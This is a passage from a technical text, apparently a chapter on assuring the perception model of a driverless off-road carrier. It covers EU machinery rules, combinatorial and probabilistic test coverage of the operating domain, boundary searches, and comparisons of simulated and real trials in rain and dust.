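The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the general AI Act to machinery law. The European Commission must add these requirements by 2 August 2028, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies. They will cover matters such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. Until machinery standards for AI exist,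 manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) states that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

According to the Department for the Economy, a machine with a learned model will count as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI must perform a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the regulation provides third-party assessment. The carrier's perception model clearly meets the first condition, and EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety.

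The condition about third-party assessment is less certain. The regulation always requires an outside assessor for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A model that keeps learning at the site would fit this description, but manufacturers may argue that one whose weights are fixed before delivery does not. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. The carrier's developer should settle the question with an assessment body before finalising the design, because an outside assessor may ask for test data that the team did not plan to collect.

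## Measuring how much of the domain data and tests cover

A developer may tell an outside assessor that the carrier's tests "cover the ODD". If the developer divides the conditions into six attributes, this can mean five tests or nearly three thousand, depending on what the developer counts.

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Visibility in dust | Over 100 m, 50–100 m, 33–50 m, 25–33 m | 4 |
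| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy | 4 |
| Ground | Dry, damp, standing water | 3 |
| Positioning | Good, marginal, lost | 3 |
| Person | Standing, walking, crouching, kneeling, partly hidden | 5 |

Some of these values deliberately lie outside the full-speed ODD. Choosing one value from each row gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,880 full combinations. At half an hour each, a crew would need 144 ten-hour days to run every combination once.

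### What the developer can count

The weakest claim is that the tests include every value at least once. Five tests are enough for this, because the longest row has five values. But those five could leave out dust at night, the combination that proved so damaging in the Brazilian camera tests.

A stronger claim is that the tests include every combination of two or three values. Software engineers call this combinatorial testing, and a set of tests that achieves it is a covering array. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset *D* as

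*C* = |*Dₜ*| / |*Uₜ*|,

where *Uₜ* is the set of all possible combinations of *t* values from different attributes, and *Dₜ* is the set of those that occur in the data.

To count the pairs of values, the developer multiplies the numbers of values in every two rows and adds the 15 products, which gives 219. Each test contains 15 pairs, so far fewer than 219 tests can cover them all. At least 20 tests are needed, because the five postures and four light conditions form 20 pairs and each test contains only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests, the product of the numbers of values in the three longest rows.

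| The tests include every | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 23 | 5 |
| Pair | 219 | 20 |
| Triple | 1,105 | 80 |
| Full combination | 2,880 | 2,880 |

The savings grow with the number of attributes. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 full combinations, but Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, cover every pair of settings with six tests. Covering every pair still leaves many combinations of three settings untested. Each test of the carrier contains 20 such triples, so 20 tests cover at most 400 of the 1,105, and they may well omit a kneeling person in thick dust at night.

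Two findings from conventional software bear on how many attributes tests need to combine. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures. According to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), covering combinations of four to six can approach exhaustive testing in some cases. In conventional software, a faulty combination often fails every time, but a perception model may miss a person in only one run out of ten under the same nominal conditions, so a single run would usually not reveal the problem.

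An assessor should also ask which formula produced a coverage figure. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) counts a pair of attributes as covered only if the tests include every combination of their values. In its example, four tests of three on-off attributes cover all the combinations for one of the three pairs of attributes, for a score of 33%. The same tests include 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so the formula used by Cody and colleagues gives 83%.

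Another possible claim is that the tests sample each condition in proportion to how often it occurs. If condition *i* takes up a share *pᵢ* of the carrier's working time and a share *qᵢ* of its tests, the sum of min(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*) over all conditions measures how closely the two sets of shares match. The sum is 1 when they are identical and 0 when the tests include none of the conditions the carrier works in. A covering array usually scores low because it gives night and daylight similar numbers of tests, even if the carrier rarely works at night.

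Finally, the developer could try to sample the model's input space. The number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 700,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, so the share of them in a test set is meaningless. Cody and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, and divided a two-dimensional summary of those numbers into 25 equal regions. A tester can count how many regions contain data. However, an empty region may correspond to no real scene, and a site manager cannot tell from a region's number what to stage on the track.

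### Impossible and rare combinations

Open ground does not stay dry in moderate or heavy rain, so the developer excludes those two pairs. This removes 480 of the 2,880 full combinations and leaves 217 pairs to cover. The developer has to state the exclusions before generating the test set, because deleting an impossible test afterwards could remove the only test with a kneeling person at night. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names ACTS and PICT among the tools that generate covering arrays.

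Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast for every large case. With six attributes this hardly matters, since a few unnecessary tests take only a couple of hours.

Wrong exclusions matter more, because they can imply others. Suppose the developer also wrongly assumes that damp or flooded ground never has dust with visibility below 50 m. That excludes four pairs directly. Combined with the rule about rain, it excludes four more, because moderate or heavy rain implies wet ground, and wet ground is assumed to rule out dust this thick. The plan would therefore omit damp ground in thick dust, which can occur on any dry morning when a crew waters the track while a truck tips dry rock beside it.

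A combination of conditions should not be excluded just because it is rare. For example, low sun and rain occur together when the sun shines under the edge of a shower, and the wet ground then reflects the glare. Suppose this happens during 0.1% of working time. With the earlier figures, a fleet of 50 carriers has about 40,000 encounters with people a year, and the limit of one miss in 20,000 allows two misses. Only 40 of the encounters would happen in rain with low sun, but a model that missed half of those people would have 20 misses, ten times the limit for the whole year.

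### Where to put the bin edges

Visibility varies continuously, so the developer has to divide it into bins. A coarser dust scale might have only three: clear (over 100 m), light (50–100 m) and thick (under 50 m). A single run at 45 m visibility would then cover the thick bin. By the earlier calculation, the lidar at that visibility still receives about six times the signal it needs to detect a dark target 17.7 m away. At 25 m visibility, in the same bin, it receives half of what it needs. Detection fails once visibility drops to about 29 m, even though the coverage report shows 100%.

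Bin edges should follow the quantity that causes the failure, here the loss of lidar signal, instead of equal steps in metres. The edges in the carrier's table are at 100, 50, 33 and 25 m, so each step cuts the lidar signal at 17.7 m by a factor of four. The collapse still falls inside a bin, but that bin is much narrower.

Cody and colleagues divided one of their attributes at the quartiles, so each bin held a quarter of the data. This is convenient but unsafe for rare conditions. If visibility exceeds 200 m in 90% of the site's records, all three quartile edges lie above 200 m, and the lowest bin groups the thickest dust with nearly clear air.

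Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes that bins are fine enough when the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. He concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically. They can at least place runs at both ends of a bin and split it if the results differ.

The developer must also count the conditions that instruments measured during the run, since wind can thin a cloud planned for 30 m visibility until visibility reaches 60 m. *WM-Cov* (2026) makes the same distinction between planned and actual conditions for driving simulations generated by a learned model. It keeps separate counts of the requested conditions that appeared and the scenarios that were valid.

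### Drawing tests from a probability model

Wiesbrock's proposal, published in September 2026, starts from an objection to combinatorial testing. A learned model will always make some errors, so its test results are statistics that apply only to the mix of conditions tested. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

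He therefore models the ODD as a probability distribution and draws the tests from it.

1. Engineers list the objects, attributes and values in the domain, along with how they relate.
2. They give each attribute its own probabilities, taken for instance from weather records.
3. They describe the dependencies. Some are strict, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are loose, such as temperature following the time of day with an adjustable amount of noise. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that keeps the individual probabilities and follows the dependencies as closely as it can.
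4. Software draws combinations from this distribution and replaces each range with a number, for example 87 km/h for a "fast" vehicle.

The worked example models a railway with weather, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the line. Its tracks have three to seven sections, whose curvature depends on the type of line. In a research project called AI-LOK, engineers took scenes from a rudimentary version of the model and rendered them in simulators as prototypes for testing an object detector. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments on a simple task, in which even rough statistical models gave better results than combinatorial selection. He says the next step is a detailed trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods. The railway example shows that engineers can build such a model, but Wiesbrock reports no measured improvement in testing from it.

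The distribution also gives testers a rule for when to stop. If *p*₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and *p* is the rate the developer expects, the number of random tests should be at least

*n* = (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here α is the risk of rejecting a model that is as good as expected, β is the risk of accepting one that only just reaches the failure limit, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. If the limit for the carrier is one miss in 20,000, the expected rate is half that, and both risks are 5%, then each *z* is 1.645 and *n* is about 630,000 encounters. No crew can stage that many, and Wiesbrock recommends using the method together with simulation.

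Random draws also produce few rare cases. A thousand draws would include rain with low sun about once. Wiesbrock considers a similar problem with a detector that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin but still meets its average target. He proposes holding skin tone constant, drawing the other conditions from their distribution for that skin tone, and requiring the detector to pass for each group. The carrier's developer can do the same for kneeling people and for dusty nights.

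The dependencies are harder to get right. Suppose it is dark for 30% of the carrier's working time and thick dust is present for 10%. Dusty darkness could then occur anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, or 3% if the two are independent. Depending on what the modeller assumes, a thousand tests could include between none and a hundred runs in dusty darkness. Wiesbrock's railway example leaves out all dependencies between the train and the cars, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. The developer should measure how often combinations known to be dangerous occur at the site.

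A sensible plan uses the covering array to guarantee that every pair occurs and the random draws to estimate the failure rate. The developer should keep the two sets of results separate, because adding the array's deliberately difficult runs to the random sample would distort the estimate.

### What US defence guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook divides test adequacy into quality, meaning how realistic each test is, and quantity, meaning enough different test points. Repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much the results vary, but not what would happen under other conditions. The guidebook defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". This is stricter than counting runs, because a run that ends in an unexplained failure adds little understanding.

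The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, other vehicles and possible enemy actions can combine in billions to trillions of ways. It warns that tests in ideal conditions overstate what a system can do. It also warns that code coverage, the share of program code that tests have run, does not necessarily show whether the whole system has been tested adequately. Its main remedy is statistical test design, which US defence regulations require. Testers choose runs for the information they provide and use the results of each round to plan the next. Another method, automatic domain randomisation, uses an algorithm to vary the scene and the sensors, but badly chosen ranges can bias the results. The chapter on adequacy sets no threshold for sufficient coverage, so the developer and the assessor must agree on one.

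The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020) is more specific, but covers UGVs on public roads. Testers choose a manoeuvre from one table and conditions from another. They start with a straight run by day, in clear weather, on a dry road without obstacles. They then vary speed, weather, road, light and obstacles as the mission requires, using any limits they have found to design the later scenarios. Taking one entry from every column gives 630,000 combinations, so testers use statistical design to decide which runs to do and how many.

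One of its examples tests whether a vehicle notices moving obstacles. It combines two levels of visibility (clear and obscured), three obstacles (adult, car and cyclist) and three speeds, with six runs for each of the 18 combinations, or 108 in all. The design has an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in success, which is enough to expose a serious weakness but far too coarse to test the carrier's requirement. If the vehicle had a 30% chance of missing the adult on each obscured run at one speed, all six of those runs would still succeed about 12% of the time.

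The procedure's categories also need refining before the carrier's developer can use them. Dust is a single category, defined as loose dust that a vehicle ahead will send into the air, with no density specified. Fog means any visibility below about 1 km, so runs at 900 m and 20 m fall into the same category. Daylight is defined as 10,000 lux and twilight as 10 lux, and the carrier's limit of 400 lux falls in the wide gap between them.

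### Training data and tests need separate counts

The model has a chance to learn the conditions covered by its training data, but the developer has evidence only about the conditions covered by the tests. If the training data include dusty nights and the tests do not, the developer does not know how well the model performs on them. If only the tests include dusty nights, the model may perform poorly on them, but the developer will find out from the test results.

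Cody and colleagues compare the two sets by computing

*S* = |*T*₂ \ *L*₂| / |*T*₂|,

where *T*₂ is the set of value pairs in the test data, *L*₂ is the set in the training data, and *T*₂ \ *L*₂ contains the pairs that only the tests include. The result is 0 if training included every pair in the tests, and 1 if it included none.

They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. The attributes were the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and the region of the compressed image space. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs of attribute values had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. Looking for missing pairs is therefore a good way to find difficult tests. However, *S* was a poor predictor of accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% as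 the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%.

The same combinations should appear in both the training and test sets, but the recordings must be independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same worker, jacket and dust cloud. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the model may pass because it has memorised the scene. The test recordings must therefore cover different days, people and stretches of track from the training recordings. If the developer retrains the model on failed tests, those tests become training data and the team has to collect new ones.

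The list of attributes should also have an independent author. If one team writes both lists and forgets kneeling, the training data and tests can each reach 100% coverage, with an *S* of zero, even though neither contains a kneeling person. Wiesbrock similarly criticizes test methods that depend on the quality of the training data, because they cannot reveal bias in that data.

### Between and beyond the named conditions

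Full coverage of the carrier's table would still not show that its perception model works between the tested values, or under conditions that nobody listed. The digit experiment supports this objection, because when digits were rotated by 90 degrees, the network recognised only 21% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training. Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no link between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But coverage predicted errors only when one of the attributes captured what had changed. In their early trials, the link disappeared when they left out the regions of compressed image space, because ink density and closed loops barely change when a digit is rotated.

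Developers can address gaps between tested values by searching for the point where performance becomes unacceptable. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) does this for software that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images. In its example, the position error is too large at 10 m visibility in fog and acceptable at 20 m. Tests at 15 m and then 12 m also pass, so the limit lies between 10 and 12 m. The method needs few tests, but it assumes that performance gets steadily worse as fog thickens. For the carrier, each step would also need repeated runs, since a single detection in dust may be due to chance.

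When several conditions vary at once, the limit of acceptable performance is a surface. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added artificial weather to road images and mapped where three vehicle detectors met a minimum score. Fog, darkness and rain at nine levels each give 729 settings. After each test, a statistical model estimated the score and its uncertainty at all the other settings, and the software selected the next test expected to settle the most pass-or-fail decisions. This method needed about 69 tests on average to find a sufficiently accurate boundary.

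The boundaries differed greatly between detectors. In medium fog at the darkest setting, the detector with the best clear-weather score was the only one of the three to fail. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, the share of wrong decisions rose from about 1% to 34.5%. The carrier's developer would therefore have to repeat the search after changing the model. A new location also matters. For a new view on a known route, the predicted boundary was right for 78% of weather settings without local tests and 82% after four such tests.

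These results apply only partly to dusty sites. The images show roads, and the detectors target vehicles. The densest artificial fog has an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 65 m, whereas the carrier's lidar is expected to fail at 29 m.

A search also has to target the right part of the boundary. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robot arms, first spreads its tests evenly and then concentrates them where the robot succeeds 30 to 70% of the time. That range is too low for a carrier that must detect people, because a carrier that detects only 70% of them is already well past the point of becoming dangerous. The developer can get an earlier warning by measuring the distance at which the model first reports a person. If that distance shrinks from 40 m to 25 m as dust thickens, the developer can see the trend before the model has missed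 anyone.

Boundary searches vary only the conditions that someone has named. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, acknowledge that the completeness of tests derived from an ODD remains theoretical. They divide the domain into small sections and use plain cubes of different sizes as obstacles, so the tests depend less on a list of objects. Tests with cubes could show whether the carrier stops for an unfamiliar obstacle, but not whether it recognises a kneeling person.

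Recordings from the site can reveal some of what the list omits. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's scenario categories. Suppose the carrier's site records 500 encounters in a month, and 15 of them fit no value in the table, such as two workers carrying a long pipe or someone on a ladder. The second measure is then 97%, and the 15 exceptions are candidates for new values. A reviewer has to find them in independent video, because the perception model's log does not include people the model missed.

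## Testing the vehicle in simulation, on proving grounds and in the field

To test whether the carrier detects a kneeling worker in dust with 30 m visibility, the developer can use a mannequin to avoid endangering a person. Someone still has to raise the dust, keep visibility near 30 m and measure it while the carrier approaches. The developer can also replay recordings, simulate the encounter, rent a weather facility, or drive at a real site and wait for dusty conditions.

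| Method | What the tester controls | Record of what was there | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Which recordings to replay | Labels added later, surveyed positions | Low per replay, high for recording and labelling | The recorded vehicle cannot react differently |
| Simulation | Every condition the model includes | Complete and exact | Low per run, high for building and checking the model | Anything the model leaves out |
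| Rain or dust facility | Intensity, within the equipment's range | Instruments beside the target | High | Short lanes, artificial drops or dust |
| Proving ground | Route, speed and obstacles, but rarely the weather | Satellite receivers on vehicle and target, video | High, mostly for crew and equipment | Situations nobody thought to stage |
| Field trial | Little beyond the route and the date | Vehicle logs and observers | Very high per rare event | Rare conditions may never occur |

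Recordings are the easiest to reuse. After each retraining, the model can process the same recording of a dusty morning, and any change in its output comes from the retraining. But if the new model detects a worker two seconds earlier, the vehicle in the recording still brakes when it did that day. A replay can therefore test perception, but it can't show whether the vehicle would have stopped.

Existing off-road recordings also lack much of the data needed to test the carrier. *STONE Dataset* (2026) reports that most were made with a front camera and at most one lidar, but no radar, so they cannot test a model that combines all three. According to its paper, *TOMD* (2025) is the first off-road dataset to record ambient light with a lux meter, so earlier datasets offer no direct reading to compare with the carrier's limit of 400 lux. For dust, *LiDARDustX* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) now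 provides a dedicated lidar dataset from unstructured roads.

Ground-truth data can also have gaps. In *One year in a forest*, the team measured the vehicle's true position with three onboard satellite receivers and corrected it afterwards with data from a fixed base station. This works well for the vehicle but does not locate people nearby. If dust hides a worker from every sensor, the person labelling the recording cannot see her either, so the missed detection is not counted. Tests that use a mannequin in place of a worker can avoid this by fitting it with a satellite receiver.

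### Simulated rain and dust, then a real gravel road

A three-year study by Mississippi State University and the US Army, dating from around 2022, compared simulated and real off-road driving. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*. They used a light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR-D4, with open-source driving software, and chose well-known algorithms over the newest ones.

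In the first year, the simulated vehicle drove at 10 m/s towards a barrier 1 m high and 2 m wide. The team compared three perception methods:

- **Lidar with a height rule.** The software divides the ground into half-metre squares and marks a square as an obstacle if the heights measured in it differ by more than half a metre.
- **Stereo camera with the same rule.** Two cameras 1 m apart supply the points instead of the lidar.
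- **Lidar with a neural network.** The network labels every lidar point, and the team trained it on simulated scans.

The 3,000 simulations amounted to about 48 hours of driving. They varied rain from 4 to 28 mm/h, dust in eight steps up to an opaque cloud directly in front of the barrier, and errors in the sensors and in the vehicle's position. The vehicle generally failed in fewer than 1% of runs in ideal conditions, and in 6.5% of runs over all conditions. All three methods got worse as rain increased, the stereo camera by far the most. The simple height rule did better in rain than the neural network.

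In the second year, the team kept the lidar height rule and compared three path planners. They ran each planner at six speeds, with nine obstacle widths and on two kinds of ground, repeating each combination 100 times for a total of 32,400 simulations. Two of the planners hit the largest obstacle more often at low speed than at high speed. The obstacle stood exactly in the middle of the lane, so passing on the left or right was equally good, and these planners did not settle on a side until it was too late. The third planner had a built-in penalty for switching sides and settled on one earlier. The carrier's slow mode therefore needs separate tests.

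In the third year the team drove the real vehicle at a cardboard box on a gravel road, 50 times at each of four speeds.

| Speed | Real runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 50 | 1 |
| 7 m/s | 50 | 4 |
| 9 m/s | 50 | 2 |
| 11 m/s | 50 | 5 |
| All speeds | 200 | 12 |

The matching simulations had no failures at all. Carruth and colleagues attribute most of the real ones to positioning. The vehicle worked out its heading from two satellite receivers, which occasionally gave a wrong heading when they started up. It then drove towards the ditch until the operator stopped it. (The causes listed for 11 m/s account for only three of the five failures, so the totals are safer to use than the breakdown.)

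The simulations had included positioning errors since the first year, but as random noise around the true position. Such noise averages out, whereas a heading that is wrong by 5° from the start takes the vehicle 1.7 m off course over 20 m.

The paper's summary states that simulated and real failure rates matched within 90% confidence intervals, but its own results show a significant difference at 11 m/s. The difference is clearer with all speeds combined, because a vehicle that truly failed in 6% of runs would have almost no chance of completing 200 without a failure. In ordinary runs, the simulator's average speeds on gravel matched the measured ones, and its paths around the box had the same basic shape. Checking only the average speeds would therefore have made the simulator seem trustworthy and missed every failure.

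The team also planned 200 runs on soft soil but completed only 54 before the field dried out for the summer. None of them failed. The real vehicle drove more slowly than the simulated one, probably because up to 45 kg of mud stuck to it and the field had ruts up to 15 cm deep, which the simulator lacked. None of the physical tests included rain or dust, so the 6.5% figure comes entirely from simulation, and the real runs that support the simulator don't cover those conditions.

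### What this means for a perception benchmark

In the first year, Carruth and colleagues recorded the outcome of each run and measured the average error of the lidar points, the obstacle map and the vehicle's path. They concluded, most importantly for assurance, that these errors did not strongly predict whether the vehicle completed the course. Errors in the lidar points were only weakly related even to errors in the map. Errors in the estimated position affected the map more clearly.

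One explanation is that a vehicle can fail even with a perfect map, as the undecided planners did. Another is that an average over lidar points, like the pixel scores of the Brazilian camera models, barely changes when the system misses a person. A lidar like the one used for *STONE Dataset* emits about 460,000 pulses per scan, and at most about 700 of them would hit a standing worker 17.7 m away.

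Suppose a supplier reports that a new model raises the carrier's benchmark score from 85% to 90%. This is evidence only about the model's performance on those test images. An assurance case also needs tests of the complete vehicle to show that the carrier is safe around people. The benchmark is still useful for rejecting models, because no planner can make up for a model that never detects kneeling people.

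However, the finding comes from only one vehicle on a straight, flat lane, with a stationary barrier as the obstacle and algorithms that were already old. The scores were also a type of average that a safety engineer might not choose. The distance at which the model first detects the obstacle could well predict collisions better, but the team did not test it. An assessor should therefore not dismiss every score, but should ask for evidence that the supplier's chosen score is related to failures of the whole vehicle.

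### Four industrial vehicles in artificial rain

The EU-funded AWARD project tested driverless goods vehicles for harsh weather. *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* (Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of four of them at a proving ground in St. Valentin, Austria. The site's outdoor rain plant is about 80 m long and 10 m high and produces 20 to 100 mm of rain per hour.

The team repeated each scenario about 20 times and marked each run as passed or failed against criteria set beforehand. In one scenario, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h approached a parked car. The team calculated a stopping distance of 18.5 m, based on a reaction time of 0.8 s and braking at 0.3 g. To pass, the vehicle had to detect the car at least 1 m before reaching that distance, keep detecting it with no gap longer than 0.2 s, and stop 1 to 3 m from it.

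| Vehicle and test speed | In dry weather | In rain |
|---|---|---|
| Airport baggage tractor, 15 km/h | Completed all scenarios satisfactorily; small blind spots at the sides | Good in moderate rain; could not operate in heavy rain |
| Port tug, 20 km/h | Good overall; did not detect vehicles coming from the side at a roundabout | Slowed to about 10 km/h in moderate rain; repeated emergency stops in heavy rain |
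| Container transporter, 20 km/h | Good overall; missed a pallet 14.4 cm high | Repeated emergency stops when driving forwards, even after the team reduced the rain |
| Forklift, 10 km/h | Missed objects 29 and 39 cm high; some hits or near misses with pedestrian dummies from the side | Few unnecessary stops; drops stayed on the camera lens |

The transporter performed worst in rain because its software configuration lacked a rain filter. No benchmark of the perception model would have revealed this, so the developer of the carrier should test the exact configuration that will go into service.

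Kivikangas and colleagues judged all four vehicles good enough to continue at the operational sites under human supervision. This is a much weaker conclusion than fitness to work unsupervised, which the forklift's results would not support. The report does not give the number of passed runs for each scenario, so an assessor cannot calculate failure rates from it. Even with those numbers, twenty repeats would be too few to show a low failure rate.

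A rain plant also has a minimum rain intensity. At St. Valentin even "light" rain means at least 20 mm/h, because the team wanted to reproduce short, intense bursts. The carrier's limit is 2.5 mm/h, so tests there could cover conditions far outside the ODD but not near its edge. At 8 m/s the carrier would also cross the plant in ten seconds. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* describes a longer road-weather facility in South Korea, a straight road over 1 km long with up to 50 mm/h of rain in one lane and an enclosed section where a visibility sensor regulates artificial fog.

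AWARD used simulation for tests that were too dangerous, too costly or, in the case of snow, impossible at the site. The simulator ran the same driving software as the real baggage tractor, and the team repeated some scenarios with identical settings in simulation and on the real tractor. In one simulated scenario, a pedestrian ran out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car. The tractor stopped in time if it was at least 10 m away when the pedestrian started running, but hit the pedestrian if it was 7.5 m away or less. With a six-tonne load, it could not stop in time from 10 m.

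Bad weather sometimes made the simulated tractor look safer. In one right turn with a full load, it hit a pedestrian in dry weather and in 20 mm/h of rain, but not in 100 mm/h of rain or in snow. The heavier rain and the snow disturbed its sensors so much that it barely moved. Testers should report completed trips as well as collisions, because a vehicle that cannot move may otherwise appear perfectly safe.

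On the real tractor, water collected near the lidars faster than it drained, and the sensors registered it as an obstacle. The simulator did not reproduce this because it had no model of the sensor housing. As in Mississippi, the simulator ran the right software and got the general behaviour right, but the real failures came from unmodelled hardware.

### Controlled tests in dust

Dust is harder to control than rain because wind moves it and it settles unevenly. In field tests by Otsuki and colleagues, a vehicle raised a dust cloud in front of cones and a mannequin. This setup is realistic, but the results are pictures of point clouds, with no measured dust density or rate of missed detections.

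*Air–Ground Collaborative Autonomous Exploration and Mapping Method for Complex Multi-Grain Pile Environments* reports a more exact test in a working grain store, where the air held about 15 mg of dust per cubic metre. The team placed a flat target at 1, 3, 5 and 8 m, measured the true distance with a laser rangefinder accurate to 1 mm, and recorded 500 frames at each position. The lidar's typical error stayed below 20 mm at every distance, while a depth camera became less accurate as the distance increased.

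That dust was probably much thinner than the carrier's limit for full speed, which is a visibility of 50 m. If each gram of dust blocks as much light as a screen of 0.5 to 1 m², a plausible range for coarse dust, the extinction coefficient is 0.0075 to 0.015 per metre and visibility is roughly 260 to 520 m. The test also extended only to 8 m, less than half the distance at which the carrier must detect a person, and nothing in it moved.

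Mines have thicker dust and working machines. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of surface mining, describes long field trials with a lidar and a 77 GHz radar mounted side by side on haul trucks. The number of radar measurements and the radar's range stayed stable. Mounting the sensors together is a good design because both face the same dust cloud at the same moment, so nobody has to reproduce the cloud to compare them. However, a stable number of measurements does not show that the radar can pick out a person beside a truck.

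Dust on the lens is easier to standardise than dust in the air. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (2026) presents a machine that automatically deposits dust on car cameras, because applying it by hand is inconsistent. For airborne dust, *Concept of a Sensor Test Environment for Dusty Agricultural Conditions* (2026) proposes a proving ground with indoor and outdoor areas, which is still at the concept stage.

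None of these tests measures how often a moving vehicle misses a person in dust of known density, the subject of the carrier's requirement, so the developer will have to stage one that does. A loaded truck can raise the dust, and a lamp and a light detector on opposite sides of the track can measure how much light gets through it.

### Checking simulated dust and rain against measurements

Simulation has to supply most of the encounters the carrier's requirement calls for, so the developer first needs to show that simulated dust affects the carrier as real dust does. The Mississippi simulator based its dust on laboratory measurements of how lidar and dust interact, but it expressed the amount of dust in "units" from 1 to 8, which someone would have to relate to visibility in metres.

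A reasonable check goes through the same chain as the data, from the air to the brakes.

1. **Measure a real cloud.** *Beyond Conventional Monitoring* describes a suitable set-up. A car drove along unsealed roads while a monitor downwind recorded the mass and the particle sizes of its dust every second. Lidar depends on how much light the dust blocks, which varies for the same mass, so the developer needs an optical measurement as well.
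2. **Compare the raw sensor data.** In both the real and the simulated cloud, this means counting how many pulses return from the dust, at what distances, and how strong the echo from the mannequin is. TechWorks' *Modelling, Simulation and Testing of automotive perception sensors* describes a road-vehicle campaign that collects such data in ordinary weather. Its lidar, radar and thermal sensors all record for 30 seconds, starting together every five minutes. That schedule would miss most dust clouds, so at the carrier's site a passing truck should trigger the recording.
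3. **Compare the perception model's output.** The useful quantities are the distance at which it first reports the mannequin and the longest run of frames in which it misses her.
4. **Compare the whole vehicle.** Jayakumar, in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*, presents metrics from a NATO research group that ask whether the simulated position, speed and tilt of a vehicle match a physical test over time. The group has defined 220 metrics and plans to compare whole distributions of results. Its own demonstration was still virtual, with a physical one to follow.

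Averages can mislead at every step, including averages of optical depth, which is the extinction added up along the beam. In clear air, the lidar described earlier receives about 128 times the signal it needs from a dark target at 17.7 m. If the simulated cloud is uniform and has an optical depth of 1.4, the lidar still receives almost eight times the minimum and detects the worker in every scan. If the real cloud alternates between 0.2 and 2.6 as it drifts past, its average is also 1.4, but the signal drops to about 0.7 of the minimum in the dense moments and the lidar misses the worker half the time. A simulation validated only on average density would show no misses. The developer therefore has to compare how density varies in the simulated and real clouds, and how long each dense patch lasts.

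Two showers with equal rainfall can also affect a lidar differently, because the same amount of water in the air blocks twice as much light when the drops are half the diameter. The check should therefore include drop sizes, both in the rain plant and in natural rain at the site. Based on AWARD's experience, someone must also spray the real sensor housing and watch where the water collects.

The developer should decide how far the simulation may differ from the recordings before comparing them, and should use recordings from days not used to tune the simulator. The result holds only for the range of conditions measured. If the lowest visibility in the real dust clouds was 40 m, a simulated run at 25 m is an extrapolation, though it may be accurate. Even a perfect dust model would not have predicted the Mississippi failures. To test for failures like those, the developer needs to inject faults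 such as a wrong heading, a frozen sensor or a delayed clock, and needs real driving to learn which faults to inject.

### Trials on real ground

Developers who know a proving ground well may be tempted to tune the vehicle to the test. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has responded by adding controlled variation to its 2026 tests. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain that the variation is meant to encourage driver assistance that works as consistently on public roads as on test tracks. Conditions in off-road trials vary widely, but testers have much less control over them.

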